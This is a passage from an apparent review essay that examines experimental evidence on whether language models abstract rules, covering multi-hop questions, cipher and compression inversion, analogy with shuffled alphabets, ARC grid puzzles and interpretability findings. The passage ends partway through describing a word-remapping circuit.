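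Scores were perfect on two facts given in the prompt, but much lower on multi-step questions in a second test in *ImplicitHop*. The prompt listed the connections in a random network of 50 to 60 points, and the models had to name a point exactly two steps from a given one. They could name a direct neighbour at least 99 per cent of the time, but a point two steps away only 9 to 40 per cent of the time, and one three steps away 12 to 24 per cent. By a rough calculation from the density of the networks, random picks would be right about 15 per cent of the time at two steps and 25 per cent at three. Each point in these networks has about three neighbours, whereas each item in the Wikidata chains leads to only one other by the relation in question. In the network test, the model also has to exclude points that it could reach in one step.

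Smaller models can fail even on a single chain in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes tests on models of up to eight billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens. The prompt gave the birth years of three people, said which of them shared a birth year with each of three others, and asked for the birth year of one of those others. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3 per cent of the time, and no model reliably did better. Changing the wording, the answer format or the subject didn't help. Models therefore seem to learn to combine two facts from a prompt only with a lot of training, and the largest ones now do it without error when the chain has no branches.

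### Ciphers

Functions are convenient for testing inversion because the tester can compute the right answer in both directions. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Rot-13 moves each letter 13 places, which is half the alphabet, so applying it twice restores the original text. Encoding and decoding are therefore the same operation, and a difference in accuracy between them can't be due to one function being harder than the other.

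McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, found a large difference in GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time.

| Original text | Decoding | Encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Probable sentence | 51% | 21% |
| Improbable sequence of words | 13% | 11% |

McCoy and colleagues explain the pattern by output probability, meaning how likely the right answer is as a piece of text. Bayes' rule shows why this matters for a model that applies the cipher imperfectly. For a given input x, the probability of an output y depends on two factors:

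p(y | x) ∝ p(x | y) × p(y)

The factor p(x | y) measures how well the output fits the input letters, and p(y) is the output's probability as text. If a model always shifted letters correctly, p(x | y) would be zero for every wrong answer, so p(y) could not affect the result. If the model is unsure of some letters, several outputs fit about equally well, and the result depends on p(y). This factor favoured the right answer when GPT-4 decoded an ordinary sentence, because that answer was English, but not when it encoded the same sentence, because the right answer was then a string of gibberish.

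If this explanation is right, decoding should lose its advantage when the original text is improbable too. The scores in the bottom row, 13 and 11 per cent, support this. Reversing the order of a list of words is also its own inverse, and GPT-4's accuracy on it was 97 per cent when the answer was a probable sentence and 53 per cent when it was not.

The cipher results are therefore poor evidence of a special difficulty with inversion. They suggest more strongly that GPT-4 lacked a general rule for shifting letters, since such a rule should work about equally well for any shift. McCoy and colleagues found that rot-13 is over a hundred times more common on the internet than a shift of 12. In their example, GPT-4 decoded a sentence correctly from rot-13, but from a shift of 12 it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet," when the original said that something was not exactly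 planned from the beginning. The wrong answer was fluent English, as one would expect if p(y) had affected the output more than the letters did.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these scores are of historical interest. The explanation may still apply to any model that carries out a procedure unreliably, but p(y) would not affect the answers of a newer model that shifts letters accurately.

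### Compressing and decompressing text

In a more recent test of inversion, models have to work out what a program does without running it. Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2026), in *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?*, used four compression methods that lose no information, so each has an exact inverse. The simplest, run-length encoding, turns "aaabbbcc" into "a3b3c2". LZW replaces repeated strings with numbers from a growing dictionary, arithmetic coding turns a text into a single fraction, and Huffman coding gives frequent characters shorter codes.

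For each of 250 texts and each method, a model had to do four tasks:

- compress the text, given the program that compresses;
- compress the text, given only the program that decompresses;
- decompress the result, given the program that decompresses;
- decompress the result, given only the program that compresses.

The second and fourth tasks require inversion, because the model has to run the given program backwards. Maveli and colleagues tested 15 open models with 1 billion to 33 billion parameters, none of them a frontier model. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, did best overall. The table shows how often at least one of its five attempts was exactly right.

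| Method | Compress, given compressor | Compress, given decompressor | Decompress, given decompressor | Decompress, given compressor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run-length | 57.6% | 66.8% | 53.2% | 61.2% |
| LZW | 18.0% | 18.7% | 12.6% | 15.4% |
| Arithmetic | 27.6% | 41.6% | 2.3% | 2.9% |
| Huffman | 0% | 0% | 7.9% | 11.1% |

Maveli and colleagues conclude that models lack the internal coherence needed to reason about code in both directions. QwQ-32B's scores don't support this very well, because it never did worse when it had to invert the program. The method and the direction of the conversion affected its scores much more than whether the program matched the task. Some other models did do worse when they had to invert the program. For example, DeepSeek Coder 33B compressed 9.6 per cent of the texts with run-length encoding when it had the compressor, but only 0.8 per cent when it had the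 decompressor.

Maveli and colleagues suggest that a decompressor can be easier to invert than a compressor is to simulate. But these are textbook algorithms, so a model that recognises one half of the pair may instead succeed by remembering the other half, without inverting anything.

The Huffman result is the most extreme. Maveli and colleagues report that all 15 models scored zero at compression, although their detailed results include one success in 250 by Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model. Compression requires the model to build a tree from the character frequencies, read off a code for every character, join the codes into one string of bits and convert that string into numbers. An error at any stage makes the answer wrong. Decompression is easier because the compressed data include the finished list of codes.

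Slips of this kind probably explain many of the other failures. On run-length compression, QwQ-32B's single attempts were exactly right 32 per cent of the time, but scored 80 per cent on a measure that gives partial credit for nearly correct text. Slips also make failure on a whole round trip hard to interpret. A model that gets each of four steps right 80 per cent of the time, with independent errors, will get all four right only 41 per cent of the time, even if it understands that the two programs are inverses.

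Maveli and colleagues then fine-tuned QwQ-32B on written-out runs of the programs. This raised its compression score to about 80 per cent for three of the four methods but left it at zero for Huffman coding. Decompression from arithmetic coding reached only 31 per cent. The size of these gains is uncertain because the test seems to have been very small. Scores such as 30.77 and 84.62 per cent match 4 and 11 right answers out of 13.

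### Turning a word problem into a function

Success on a test of composition or inversion always leaves open whether the model would go on succeeding on cases that the test did not include. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, base an argument on this problem, which the philosopher Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein. Imagine someone who has never added a number as large as 57. All their past sums fit addition, but they also fit a different function, which Kripke called "quus":

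x quus y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise

Kripke argued that no finite record of right answers can show which function a person means by "plus". Barman and colleagues conclude from this that success on a benchmark cannot establish that a model has learned a rule. The argument is sound, but it rules out only certainty about anyone's grasp of a rule. Nobody takes it to show that people cannot add, and it allows that some tests are better evidence than others.

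Their proposal for a better test is to ask for the rule separately from the answer. They took 214 school-level word problems and paired each with a new one that has the same structure. In one, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, of which she eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest at $2 each. In its partner, a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks, keeps 89 for testing and 53 for calibration, and sells the rest at $17 each. The model first had to write the general function behind Janet's income, which is

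f(a, b, c, d) = (a − b − c) × d

and then apply its own function to the laboratory's numbers to get $3,485. Separately, it had to solve the laboratory problem directly.

Qwen3-32B solved 91.6 per cent of the new problems directly, and the smaller Qwen3-8B solved 90.2 per cent. When each model used a function it had written itself, the scores were 86.9 and 72.0 per cent. A benchmark that counted only direct answers would not have shown this difference. Qwen3-32B wrote a correct function for 191 of the 214 problems and applied it correctly in 181 of those cases. Writing such a function comes close to abstraction by the minimal definition, since the model separates a relation from particular numbers and uses it on new ones. However, the test made this easier by telling the model which quantities to treat as variables.

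Barman and colleagues put more weight on their results with larger numbers. When each problem included a 13-digit number, Qwen3-32B's score using the function it had written fell to 43.5 per cent. The score for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B fell from 59.3 to 2.3 per cent, although the model still wrote the right function more than 85 per cent of the time. The researchers interpret this as a failure to apply a rule reliably as its domain grows.

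Their own control experiment supports a simpler explanation. With 13-digit numbers, Qwen3-32B solved only 36.4 per cent of the problems directly, or 45.3 per cent when the prompt listed the values of the variables, as it did for the function. Using its own function therefore lowered the model's accuracy very little compared with solving the problem directly from the same list. Most of the decline must come from calculating exactly with very large numbers, in a limited space and with Qwen's reasoning mode turned off. Many people who understand how to work out Janet's income would also make mistakes when multiplying 13-digit numbers.

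Another of their experiments is harder to explain away. They gave models an explicit rule for column addition with carrying and asked them to write down every step. On five-digit sums, Qwen3-32B gave the right total 90 times out of 100, but its written steps were also correct in only 24 of those cases. For example, it correctly answered 96,460 for 55,900 + 40,560, but the steps it had written lead to 100,000. Across sums of all lengths, only 28 of its 594 correct totals matched the result of its written steps.

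The model evidently had some other way of adding, so its correct totals are not evidence that it followed the rule in the prompt. Similarly, the chain of thought a model writes is not always what produces its answer. In Balesni and colleagues' experiment it very probably did produce the answer, because the models could give the right city only after writing the spouse's name.

### Which models the scores describe

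The ten models in Barman and colleagues' tests had at most 70 billion parameters, and neither they nor the 15 in the compression test included a leading commercial system. Open models are practical for testers, who can fine-tune them and control their settings. Detkov and colleagues included much larger models but did not measure how much chain of thought would have helped them. Low scores in these tests are therefore weak evidence about a frontier model that can write out its reasoning, and for the same reason they can go out of date within months.

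Repeating an old test on a newer model does not fully solve this problem, because the newer model may have been trained on a public benchmark's questions and answers. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that their models may already have seen the original word problems. Questions like the one about Nadia's favourite language are less vulnerable to this, because testers can invent new people for every model while still drawing on real knowledge for the second fact.

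## Experiments on analogy in unfamiliar material

An analogy is a mapping between two domains that preserves the relations among their parts. A model that has abstracted a relation should be able to apply it by analogy to material it has never seen. Researchers test this by taking problems that models solve well and replacing the letters, symbols or words while keeping the relations the same. If accuracy falls, the earlier success probably depended on the familiar material, unless the new problems are harder for some other reason. Most of the disagreement about these experiments is over whether the new problems are harder for another reason.

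### Letter strings and shuffled alphabets

If abcd changes to abce, what does ijkl change to? Most people answer ijkm. They notice that the last letter moved forward one place in the alphabet, and they do the same to l. One could also defend ijke, because the last letter became e, but people rarely give that answer. In harder problems the target might be iijjkkll, where the whole last group has to change to give iijjkkmm.

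Training text contains the alphabet in order so often that a model could find the letter after l without any general idea of what "next" means. A shuffled alphabet removes this help. Suppose the prompt states that the letters now begin

h q d m t b x k r

and that hqdm changes to hqdt. What does tbxk change to? In this order t follows m and r follows k, so the answer is tbxr. A model that relies on the ordinary alphabet might answer tbxl. The rule "replace the last letter with the next one in the list" works in both alphabets, but a memory of the sequence jklm helps in only one of them.

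Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) began the debate in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* by giving letter-string problems in the ordinary alphabet to GPT-3 and 57 students. GPT-3's odds of a right answer were 1.76 times the students' odds. (If the students had been right half the time, GPT-3 would have been right 64 per cent of the time.) Its lead came mainly from problems without complications such as doubled letters, and it tended to have trouble with the same kinds of problem as the students. It also did well when the target consisted of words. For example, if pqr changes to pqs, then "cold cool warm" should change to "cold cool hot". Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had an abstract notion of succession that it could apply to both letters and temperatures.

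Another test used newly invented problems that could not have been in the training data. Each problem was a three-by-three table of digits with one cell missing. GPT-3 beat the average of 40 students on every type of problem, though the best student made no mistakes. But GPT-3 depended much more than the students on the layout. In some problems, the digits in one cell of a row depended on which digits the other two cells contained, regardless of their positions within the cells. When matching digits no longer lined up, the students' odds of a right answer fell by about half and GPT-3's fell by 94 per cent. Someone who had grasped the rule would not need the digits to line up, so GPT-3's success on problems where they did is weaker evidence of abstraction than its overall score suggests.

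Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and people on analogy problems using the ordinary alphabet, shuffled alphabets and symbols in place of letters. According to the summary by Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024), the models solved about 60 per cent of problems in the ordinary alphabet, somewhat fewer than adults did. The models' accuracy dropped sharply with shuffled alphabets, and they had great difficulty with symbols. People did about as well with the unfamiliar alphabets as with the ordinary one.

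Lewis and Mitchell also checked whether the models understood the new alphabets by asking which letter came just after or just before a given one. The models were generally right, so it seems their errors can't be explained by an inability to read the alphabets.

### The reply about counting

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, accept that GPT-4 does badly with shuffled alphabets, but they attribute this to its difficulty with counting. The problems require working out where each letter stands in the new order, and language models were known to be bad at this sort of counting. The researchers therefore tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Some problems moved a letter by one place and others by two, and about a hundred people solved each kind.

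Without running code, GPT-4 solved 21.7 per cent of the problems. With code, it did about as well as people. Writing out its reasoning instead helped somewhat, but it still did much worse than people. When the researchers told the version that could run code not to do so, it scored 22.5 per cent, so the improvement came from running code. GPT-4 wrote the code itself, without being told to, and used it only to turn letters into position numbers.

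In a separate check, GPT-4 had to say how far apart two letters were in the shuffled alphabet, when the distance was at most two places. It was right 10.8 per cent of the time, which is worse than picking at random from the possible distances. Lewis and Mitchell's models could generally name the next letter, but that check supplied a letter and a relation and asked for another letter. In an analogy, the solver first has to work out the relation between two letters, such as m and t. The two findings are compatible because a model may be able to do one of these tasks without the other, much as it may be able to name someone's mother but not her son.

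The reply is a good answer to the claim that GPT-4 could solve only problems that resembled its training data, because the order of the letters was arbitrary and the model had to recognise by itself that position in the list mattered. It is less convincing as evidence that GPT-4 had a notion of "next" independent of familiar sequences. The code turns the change from hqdm to hqdt into a change from 1 2 3 4 to 1 2 3 5, and the whole numbers are a very familiar sequence. Webb and colleagues respond that people also solve unfamiliar problems by recasting them in familiar terms. That is true, but people did not need code to do so here, and the code did the part of the task that the shuffling had made difficult.

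GPT-4's low scores without code are poor evidence that it lacked the relation, because it may have failed to find the positions. Its high scores with code show that it could choose a suitable way to represent a new problem, which a system that only recalled stored strings could not do.

### Children, adults and invented alphabets

Stevenson and colleagues gave simpler problems to adults, to children aged seven to nine and to four models released in 2024. There were five problems in the Latin alphabet and five matching ones in each of two less familiar alphabets. One was Greek, which the models received as names such as "alpha". The other was an ordered list of symbols that began

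\* @ % ! ^ # ~ $ {

In that list, if "\* @" changes to "\* %", then "~ $" should change to "~ {". The table shows the share of correct answers.

| | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

GPT-4o did much better than the children with Latin letters and much worse with symbols. The children's average was modest, but it did not depend on the alphabet, as one would expect if they were using a rule about order. Their lower scores on Latin letters are therefore better evidence of abstraction than GPT-4o's.

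The models had trouble specifically with the order of characters. When Stevenson and colleagues tested one rule at a time, every model could repeat a character in any alphabet, which requires no knowledge of the alphabet. With symbols, all four had trouble with rules that involved the previous character or the one two places on. Some of this trouble came from reading the list, since models were also worse at naming the character two places away when asked directly. But Claude 3.5's score on the analogies fell from 68 to 46 per cent even though it answered such direct questions about equally well in all three alphabets.

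The scoring was strict in counting literal answers as wrong. If ab changes to ac, for example, the literal rule "put c at the end" changes gh to gc. Adults and children never gave such answers, but GPT-4o did 13 per cent of the time. Accepting them would raise its score over all three alphabets from 65 to 78 per cent, above the children's 66, but would not remove the drop between alphabets, even if all the literal answers had been in Greek or symbols. A literal rule also carries over less than the usual one, because it copies a particular letter instead of a relation.

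The models were limited to ten tokens per answer, so they could not write out their reasoning, let alone run code. The children had no such limit on their thinking. The experiment therefore shows that the four models did not have a notion of "next" that they could apply immediately to a new list. It doesn't show that they could not have worked out the answers, and newer models with time to reason might well do so.

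### From the meanings of words to symbols

Letter strings contain only order and repetition. In *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024) tested whether people and models could transfer relations between word meanings to strings of symbols. In one problem, "square" goes with C C C, "rectangle" with c c c and "circle" with C C. "Oval" should then go with c c, because an oval is to a circle roughly as a rectangle is to a square.

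A solver can also reach c c without reading the words, by noticing that capitals are followed by small letters. The researchers therefore included a version with the words removed, and designed other problems in which the symbols helped much less. In one of these, "torso" goes with V, "foot" with Z, "head" with M and "shirt" with V#V. "Hat" should then go with M#M, since a hat covers the head as a shirt covers the torso. Someone who looked only at the symbols would have four reasonable answers to choose from, and would be right a quarter of the time.

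Another set of problems required knowledge that the prompt did not contain. "Horse" and "cat" are paired with four asterisks, "ant" with six exclamation marks, "chicken" with two and "spider" with eight. Mammals get asterisks, other animals get exclamation marks, and there is one mark for each leg, so "human" should be paired with two asterisks. No example shows two asterisks, so the problem also tests composition, since the solver has to separate the two properties and combine them in a new way.

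On problems of this second kind, the best model did at least as well as people in every condition, and better when it had to combine two properties, which people found hardest. On the problems about relations between words, the best models also reached human level in several conditions. But reordering the examples or adding an irrelevant pair, such as "pillow" and a random string, hurt the models more than it hurt people. Musker and colleagues conclude that language models show one way analogy could arise from general learning, but probably not the way it works in people.

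These results make it hard to treat failures on the shuffled alphabets as evidence of a general inability. The best models inferred the rule and applied it to a new word, even though the pairings of words and symbols were invented for the experiment and so could not have been memorized. The task did not require finding positions in a long list, which fits the explanation that counting caused much of the difficulty with the alphabets. The sensitivity to irrelevant pairs is still a weakness, because a rule about squares and rectangles should not depend on whether a pillow appears in the prompt.

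### Nouns from invented adjectives

A model might generalise correctly to new material without a rule, by comparing each new item with similar ones it has stored. For regular patterns, rules and analogy give the same answers. Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, therefore studied an irregular one. English turns adjectives into nouns with "-ity" or "-ness". Adjectives in "-able" nearly always take "-ity" and those in "-ish" take "-ness", but adjectives in "-ive" and "-ous" vary, as in "sensitivity" and "secretiveness".

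The researchers worked with GPT-J, an older open model whose training text is public. From that text they extracted the adjectives with these endings and the nouns formed from them, and they fitted two kinds of simple cognitive model to the pairs. The rule model learns rules such as "after -tive, add -ity" and how reliable each one is. The analogy model stores all the pairs and uses them to choose the ending for a new adjective, giving the most weight to the most similar stored words. Each model had one version that counted every word once and another that counted every occurrence, which gave common words more influence.

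They then made up 200 adjectives, such as "cormasive" and "friquish", and compared the nouns that each cognitive model predicted with the nouns that GPT-J gave the higher probability. The table shows how often each cognitive model's predictions matched GPT-J's.

| Ending | Rules, words | Rules, occurrences | Analogy, words | Analogy, occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
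| -ish | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| -ive | 65.8% | 66.2% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| -ous | 65.7% | 61.3% | 61.0% | 70.3% |

The invented adjective "pepulative" illustrates the difference. The rule model predicted "pepulativity", since most adjectives with similar endings take "-ity". But "manipulative" is especially similar to "pepulative", and "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the training text, compared with 26 for "manipulativity". The analogy model that counted occurrences predicted "pepulativeness", and so did GPT-J.

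For the variable endings, the analogy model agreed with GPT-J more often than the better rule model did, by 4.6 percentage points for "-ous" and 2.6 for "-ive", and the second lead was not statistically significant. Hofmann and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they describe the analogy model as a much better match. The version of the analogy model that counted each word once agreed with GPT-J less often than either rule model did, so the choice between counting words and counting occurrences mattered at least as much as the choice between rules and analogy.

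The evidence from real words is better. GPT-J favoured the correct noun more strongly if it had occurred more than a hundred times in the training text than if it had occurred ten times or fewer, even for the most regular endings. According to the usual rule theories, frequency should make no difference to these nouns, because a speaker who knows that adjectives in "-ish" take "-ness" does not need to store "selfishness". The finding is strong evidence against the idea that GPT-J handles regular nouns by rule alone. However, GPT-J could have the rule and also remember common words, in which case memory would add to its confidence in those words.

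Twenty-two native speakers also chose between the nouns. The analogy model again fitted best, but this time it was the version that counted each word once. It agreed with the speakers' majority on 76 per cent of the "-ive" words and 64 per cent of the "-ous" words. GPT-J agreed on 63 and 50 per cent, and GPT-4 on only 44 and 40 per cent. (With 50 words for each ending, GPT-4's figures are not clearly below the 50 per cent that a coin toss would give.)

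If people also form these nouns by analogy, they differ from GPT-J in what they treat as an example. A person seems to treat "manipulativeness" as one example of a noun ending in "-ness", however often they have met it, whereas GPT-J gives it more weight each time it appears. Ignoring repetitions is a modest form of abstraction, and neither language model appeared to do it. People also find a rare word like "precancellation" familiar because they recognise its parts, but the probabilities that GPT-J gave to rare words showed no such effect.

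### Grid puzzles and the rules behind the answers

The best-known test of abstraction in AI systems is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1), a set of coloured-grid puzzles that François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) described ARC as challenging even for enormous language models. In late 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 88 per cent on one ARC test set. Humans had averaged 64 per cent on a somewhat easier set. Reasoning models, which produce a long chain of thought before they answer, now commonly score above the human level on ARC-AGI-1.

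A solver can produce the correct grid without finding the intended rule, because several rules can fit all the grids in a puzzle. Suppose a puzzle shows rows of three coloured cells, and the answer is always the colour in the middle. Language models usually receive the colours as numbers, with blue as 1, red as 2 and green as 3. In the row blue, red, green, the middle colour is red. Red also has the second-smallest number, so a model that picks the second-smallest number gets the right answer. In the row red, blue, green, the same model would still answer red, but the middle colour is blue. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro stated rules much like this number-based one for a real puzzle of this kind, and both produced the correct grid.

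Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases systematically in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 easier puzzles about concepts such as "inside and outside", and asked three reasoning models for the rule as well as the grid. Team members then judged whether each rule captured the intended idea, fitted the examples in an unintended way, or was wrong. The table gives results for models that could run code.

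| | Right grids, from numbers | Share of these with an unintended or wrong rule | Right grids, from images | Intended rules, from images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

People, who saw images, produced 73 per cent of the grids correctly, and only about 7 per cent of these came with an unintended or wrong rule. When o3 received the grids as numbers, it was slightly more accurate than people, but it gave the intended rule less often.

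The gap between people and models could be smaller than it appears. The researchers could not classify about 19 per cent of the rules that people gave for correct grids. If all of those rules were unintended, the human figure would be about 26 per cent, close to o3's. That is unlikely, but the size of the gap depends on how many of them were. People also never saw the numbers, so they could not exploit them. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might take some of the same shortcuts if they saw the numbers.

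A model's stated rule may also not be the one it used. The rules matched the models' own grids in more than 90 per cent of cases, even when the grids were wrong. This is some evidence that the models used the rules they stated, but it is not conclusive, since Barman and colleagues' experiment with column addition showed that a model can reach the right total while writing steps that lead to a different one. The rules were also unstable. When the team ran each model three times on 48 puzzles, the rule fell into the same category all three times in only about 55 per cent of cases. The figures are therefore safer to read as a general tendency than as proof that o3 has or lacks the concept behind a particular puzzle.

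With images, by contrast, accuracy understated how often the models identified the intended rule. All three models stated the rule more often than they produced the correct grid, four times as often in Gemini's case. Many of the failures came from misjudging the size of a grid or the position of an object.

A newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, also seems to depend on the familiar coding. In a preliminary test, Beger and colleagues replaced the digits in ARC-AGI-1 and its successor ARC-AGI-2 with symbols such as "!" and "?". The codes are arbitrary, so the puzzles were logically unchanged, but the model's accuracy fell substantially on both sets. The test resembles the one with the shuffled alphabet, except that a solver does not have to find positions in an unfamiliar list, so the counting explanation does not apply in the same way. The researchers suspect that training on ARC puzzles has fitted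 models to the usual digits. Unusual symbols might also be harder to read accurately in a large grid, and the test was too small to separate these explanations.

Using more test grids for each puzzle can help catch accidental rules. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles from the same concepts, each with three examples and ten test grids. The best of the open models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got at least one grid right on 93 per cent of the puzzles but all ten on only 23 per cent. On a benchmark with one test grid per puzzle, it would get full credit for many rules that work only some of the time. Occasional slips add up over ten grids, as they do over a round trip of compression, but they alone would not explain why the score depended so much on the concept. The model got 83 per cent of grids right in puzzles about the centre of something,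 but only 36 per cent in puzzles about whether things were the same or different.

Three examples may fit too many rules. Mondorf and colleagues also trained a small network from scratch on the examples from all the puzzles. It got 18 per cent of the test grids right when it had three examples for each puzzle, and 77 per cent when it had 24. With 24 examples it also solved all ten grids on 58 per cent of the puzzles, more than any of the large models had managed with three. The extra examples presumably ruled out many of the accidental patterns. People usually find the intended rule from two or three examples, so they must begin with a better idea of which rules are likely.

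## Evidence from the models' internal representations

A model's answers can show that it handles new cases, but the minimal definition of abstraction also requires an internal state that stands for the rule or relation. Researchers who have a model's weights can search for such a state directly, since they can read every number the network computes. But much of what they find may not affect the model's answers.

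### Reading, altering and tracing

The simplest method, probing, tests whether a property can be read from a model's activations, the numbers its units produce as it processes a text. Researchers usually train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise the property from the activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the property, but the model may not use that information.

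The toy memory shows why. Its matrix W = b aᵀ + c bᵀ turns Paul's vector b into the vector c for his father, Mark. Suppose that Paul's vector also has a component d, of length one and at right angles to a and b, which records that he is left-handed. Then

dᵀ(b + d) = 1, but W(b + d) = Wb = c

A probe that computes the first product detects left-handedness perfectly, but the memory returns Mark whether or not d is present, so the probe's success doesn't show that the memory uses d. Comparing how similar the activations from different prompts are has the same limitation.

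Intervention means changing activations while the model is running and checking whether the answer changes. Researchers can ablate a component (remove its contribution) to test whether the model needs it. They can also patch an activation by copying it from one prompt into the processing of another. If the answer then fits the first prompt, that activation was enough to change it. Removing d from Paul's vector would not change the answer, which would show that the memory doesn't use d.

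Tracing follows a computation from the input to the answer. It provides causal evidence only because researchers patch or ablate components to check the links between them. These interventions can also mislead. Removing one component may have no effect because others do the same job, and a large change may put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use.

### Symbol-like states

In an ABA pattern, such as "mint pole mint", the third word repeats the first. In an ABB pattern, such as "mint pole pole", it repeats the second. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3 70B two examples of one pattern and an unfinished third example. (This is Yukang Yang, not the Yang who studied two-hop questions.) The model completed 95 per cent correctly. The words were chosen at random, so associations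 between particular words could not have helped. Marcus used patterns like these in 1999 to argue that infants learn rules.

Yang and colleagues found three groups of attention heads that did most of the computation when a model was given input such as "mint pole mint", "rust calf rust" and "lamp frog".

- In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" link the last word of each example to its earlier occurrence and pass on the position of that occurrence. The second "mint" gets a state that means roughly "same as the first word".
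- In middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" use these states to predict that the next word should also repeat the first.
- In later layers, "retrieval heads" fetch the first word of the unfinished example, "lamp".

To test the early heads, the researchers patched activations between prompts with examples like "mint pole mint" and "pole mint mint". Both examples end in "mint", but it repeats the first word in one and the second word in the other. Patching the heads' output at that final word moved the model towards the answer that the other rule would give, so the output must have carried information about the rule. When the researchers ablated the most important heads of each kind, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they instead ablated the least important heads in the same layers, they had to remove almost all of them to get the same effect.

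This is good evidence of an abstraction, though a modest one, since the task has only two rules. The abstraction is also imperfect, because the states still carried some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest this could explain why models sometimes reason better about some subjects than others. If they are right about the mechanism, Llama 3 70B partly fits the second half of Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma, in which a network implements a symbol system.

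Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on similar patterns to find out when such states develop. They averaged the activations at the third word over many ABA examples (e_A) and over many ABB examples (e_B). In a new ABA prompt, they then replaced the activation z with

z − e_A + e_B

at every layer. The flip rate is the share of prompts for which this change, or its opposite in an ABB prompt, makes the network give the other rule's answer. The table shows the rate when each network first reached 95 per cent accuracy.

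| Words in the vocabulary | Rules | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0% |
| 100 | 2 | 5% |
| 100 | 10 | 95% |
| 500 or more | 2 | close to 100% |

The networks with 100 words and two rules answered new prompts correctly, although the intervention hardly ever changed their answers. Li and Webb believe these networks relied on simple statistics about the words. With much longer training, the flip rate rose sharply. Other networks with the same small vocabulary were trained on text in which each word always played the same role, A or B. They did well on new prompts of that kind but failed when the roles were swapped. Networks with larger vocabularies did well even with the roles swapped. An ordinary accuracy score would not have shown these differences. A network with a low flip rate may still have a rule, but represent it in a way that this intervention does not affect.

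The variety of the training data mattered more than the network's design. Even a plain network with no attention reached a flip rate of 100 per cent in all five runs. But the small transformers reproduced only part of the mechanism found in Llama 3 70B. They developed symbol abstraction heads and then applied the rule to the unfinished example differently, by gradually rotating the vectors so that the output layer could read the right word.

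### Composition through induction heads

Composition can also happen between layers, when one layer uses another's output. A model that reads "A B C", then some other text, then "A B" again can continue with "C" by copying the earlier sequence. An attention head called an induction head makes this possible. First, a head in an earlier layer adds a record of the preceding token to each token's state, so the state at C records that B came before it. At the second B, the induction head finds the state with that record and copies its token, C.

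Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, trained very small transformers to copy repeated sequences of 10 to 19 tokens, then tested them on 25-token sequences with different token frequencies. A one-layer network learned only which tokens were common. A two-layer network began the same way but later suddenly learned to copy and could handle the new sequences. At the same point, the directions in which its first layer wrote output became aligned with those from which its second layer read. The network needed varied examples to learn the rule. When the repeated sequences came from a pool of fewer than 740, it did not learn the rule within 20,000 training steps, though it could memorise a small pool.

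The alignment is a correlation, but the researchers also intervened in more than ten pretrained models with up to 70 billion parameters. One prompt says that Henry and Blake had an argument, then stops just before naming the person Henry spoke to afterwards, so the natural next word is "Blake". In another version, strings of punctuation replace the names. Zhong reports that removing induction heads greatly reduced accuracy with the punctuation but not with the ordinary names. He infers that the models rely on memorised facts for familiar text and use both memorised facts and induction heads for unfamiliar text.

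The results with punctuation are good evidence that the models apply a general copying rule to unfamiliar items. The results with ordinary names are harder to interpret, because something other than memory could have made up for the missing heads. But they show that a model can answer a familiar question correctly without the mechanism it needs for an unfamiliar one.

### A circuit for remapping words

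Lake and Baroni's meta-learning experiments showed that a small transformer can learn to use invented words from a few examples. In *Circuit explained*, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026) traced how a similar network does this. Suppose the examples show that A means red, B means blue and D means pink, and that "B S D" gives PINK BLUE PINK. The network has to work out that "A S B" gives BLUE RED BLUE. It solved 94 per cent of 2,000 new problems, using three steps.

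1. It replaces the colours in the example with the positions of the words they stand for. D is the third word of "B S D" and B is the first, so PINK BLUE PINK becomes 3, 1, 3.
2. It attaches the same positions to the colours in the question. In "A S B", red gets position 1 and blue gets position 3.
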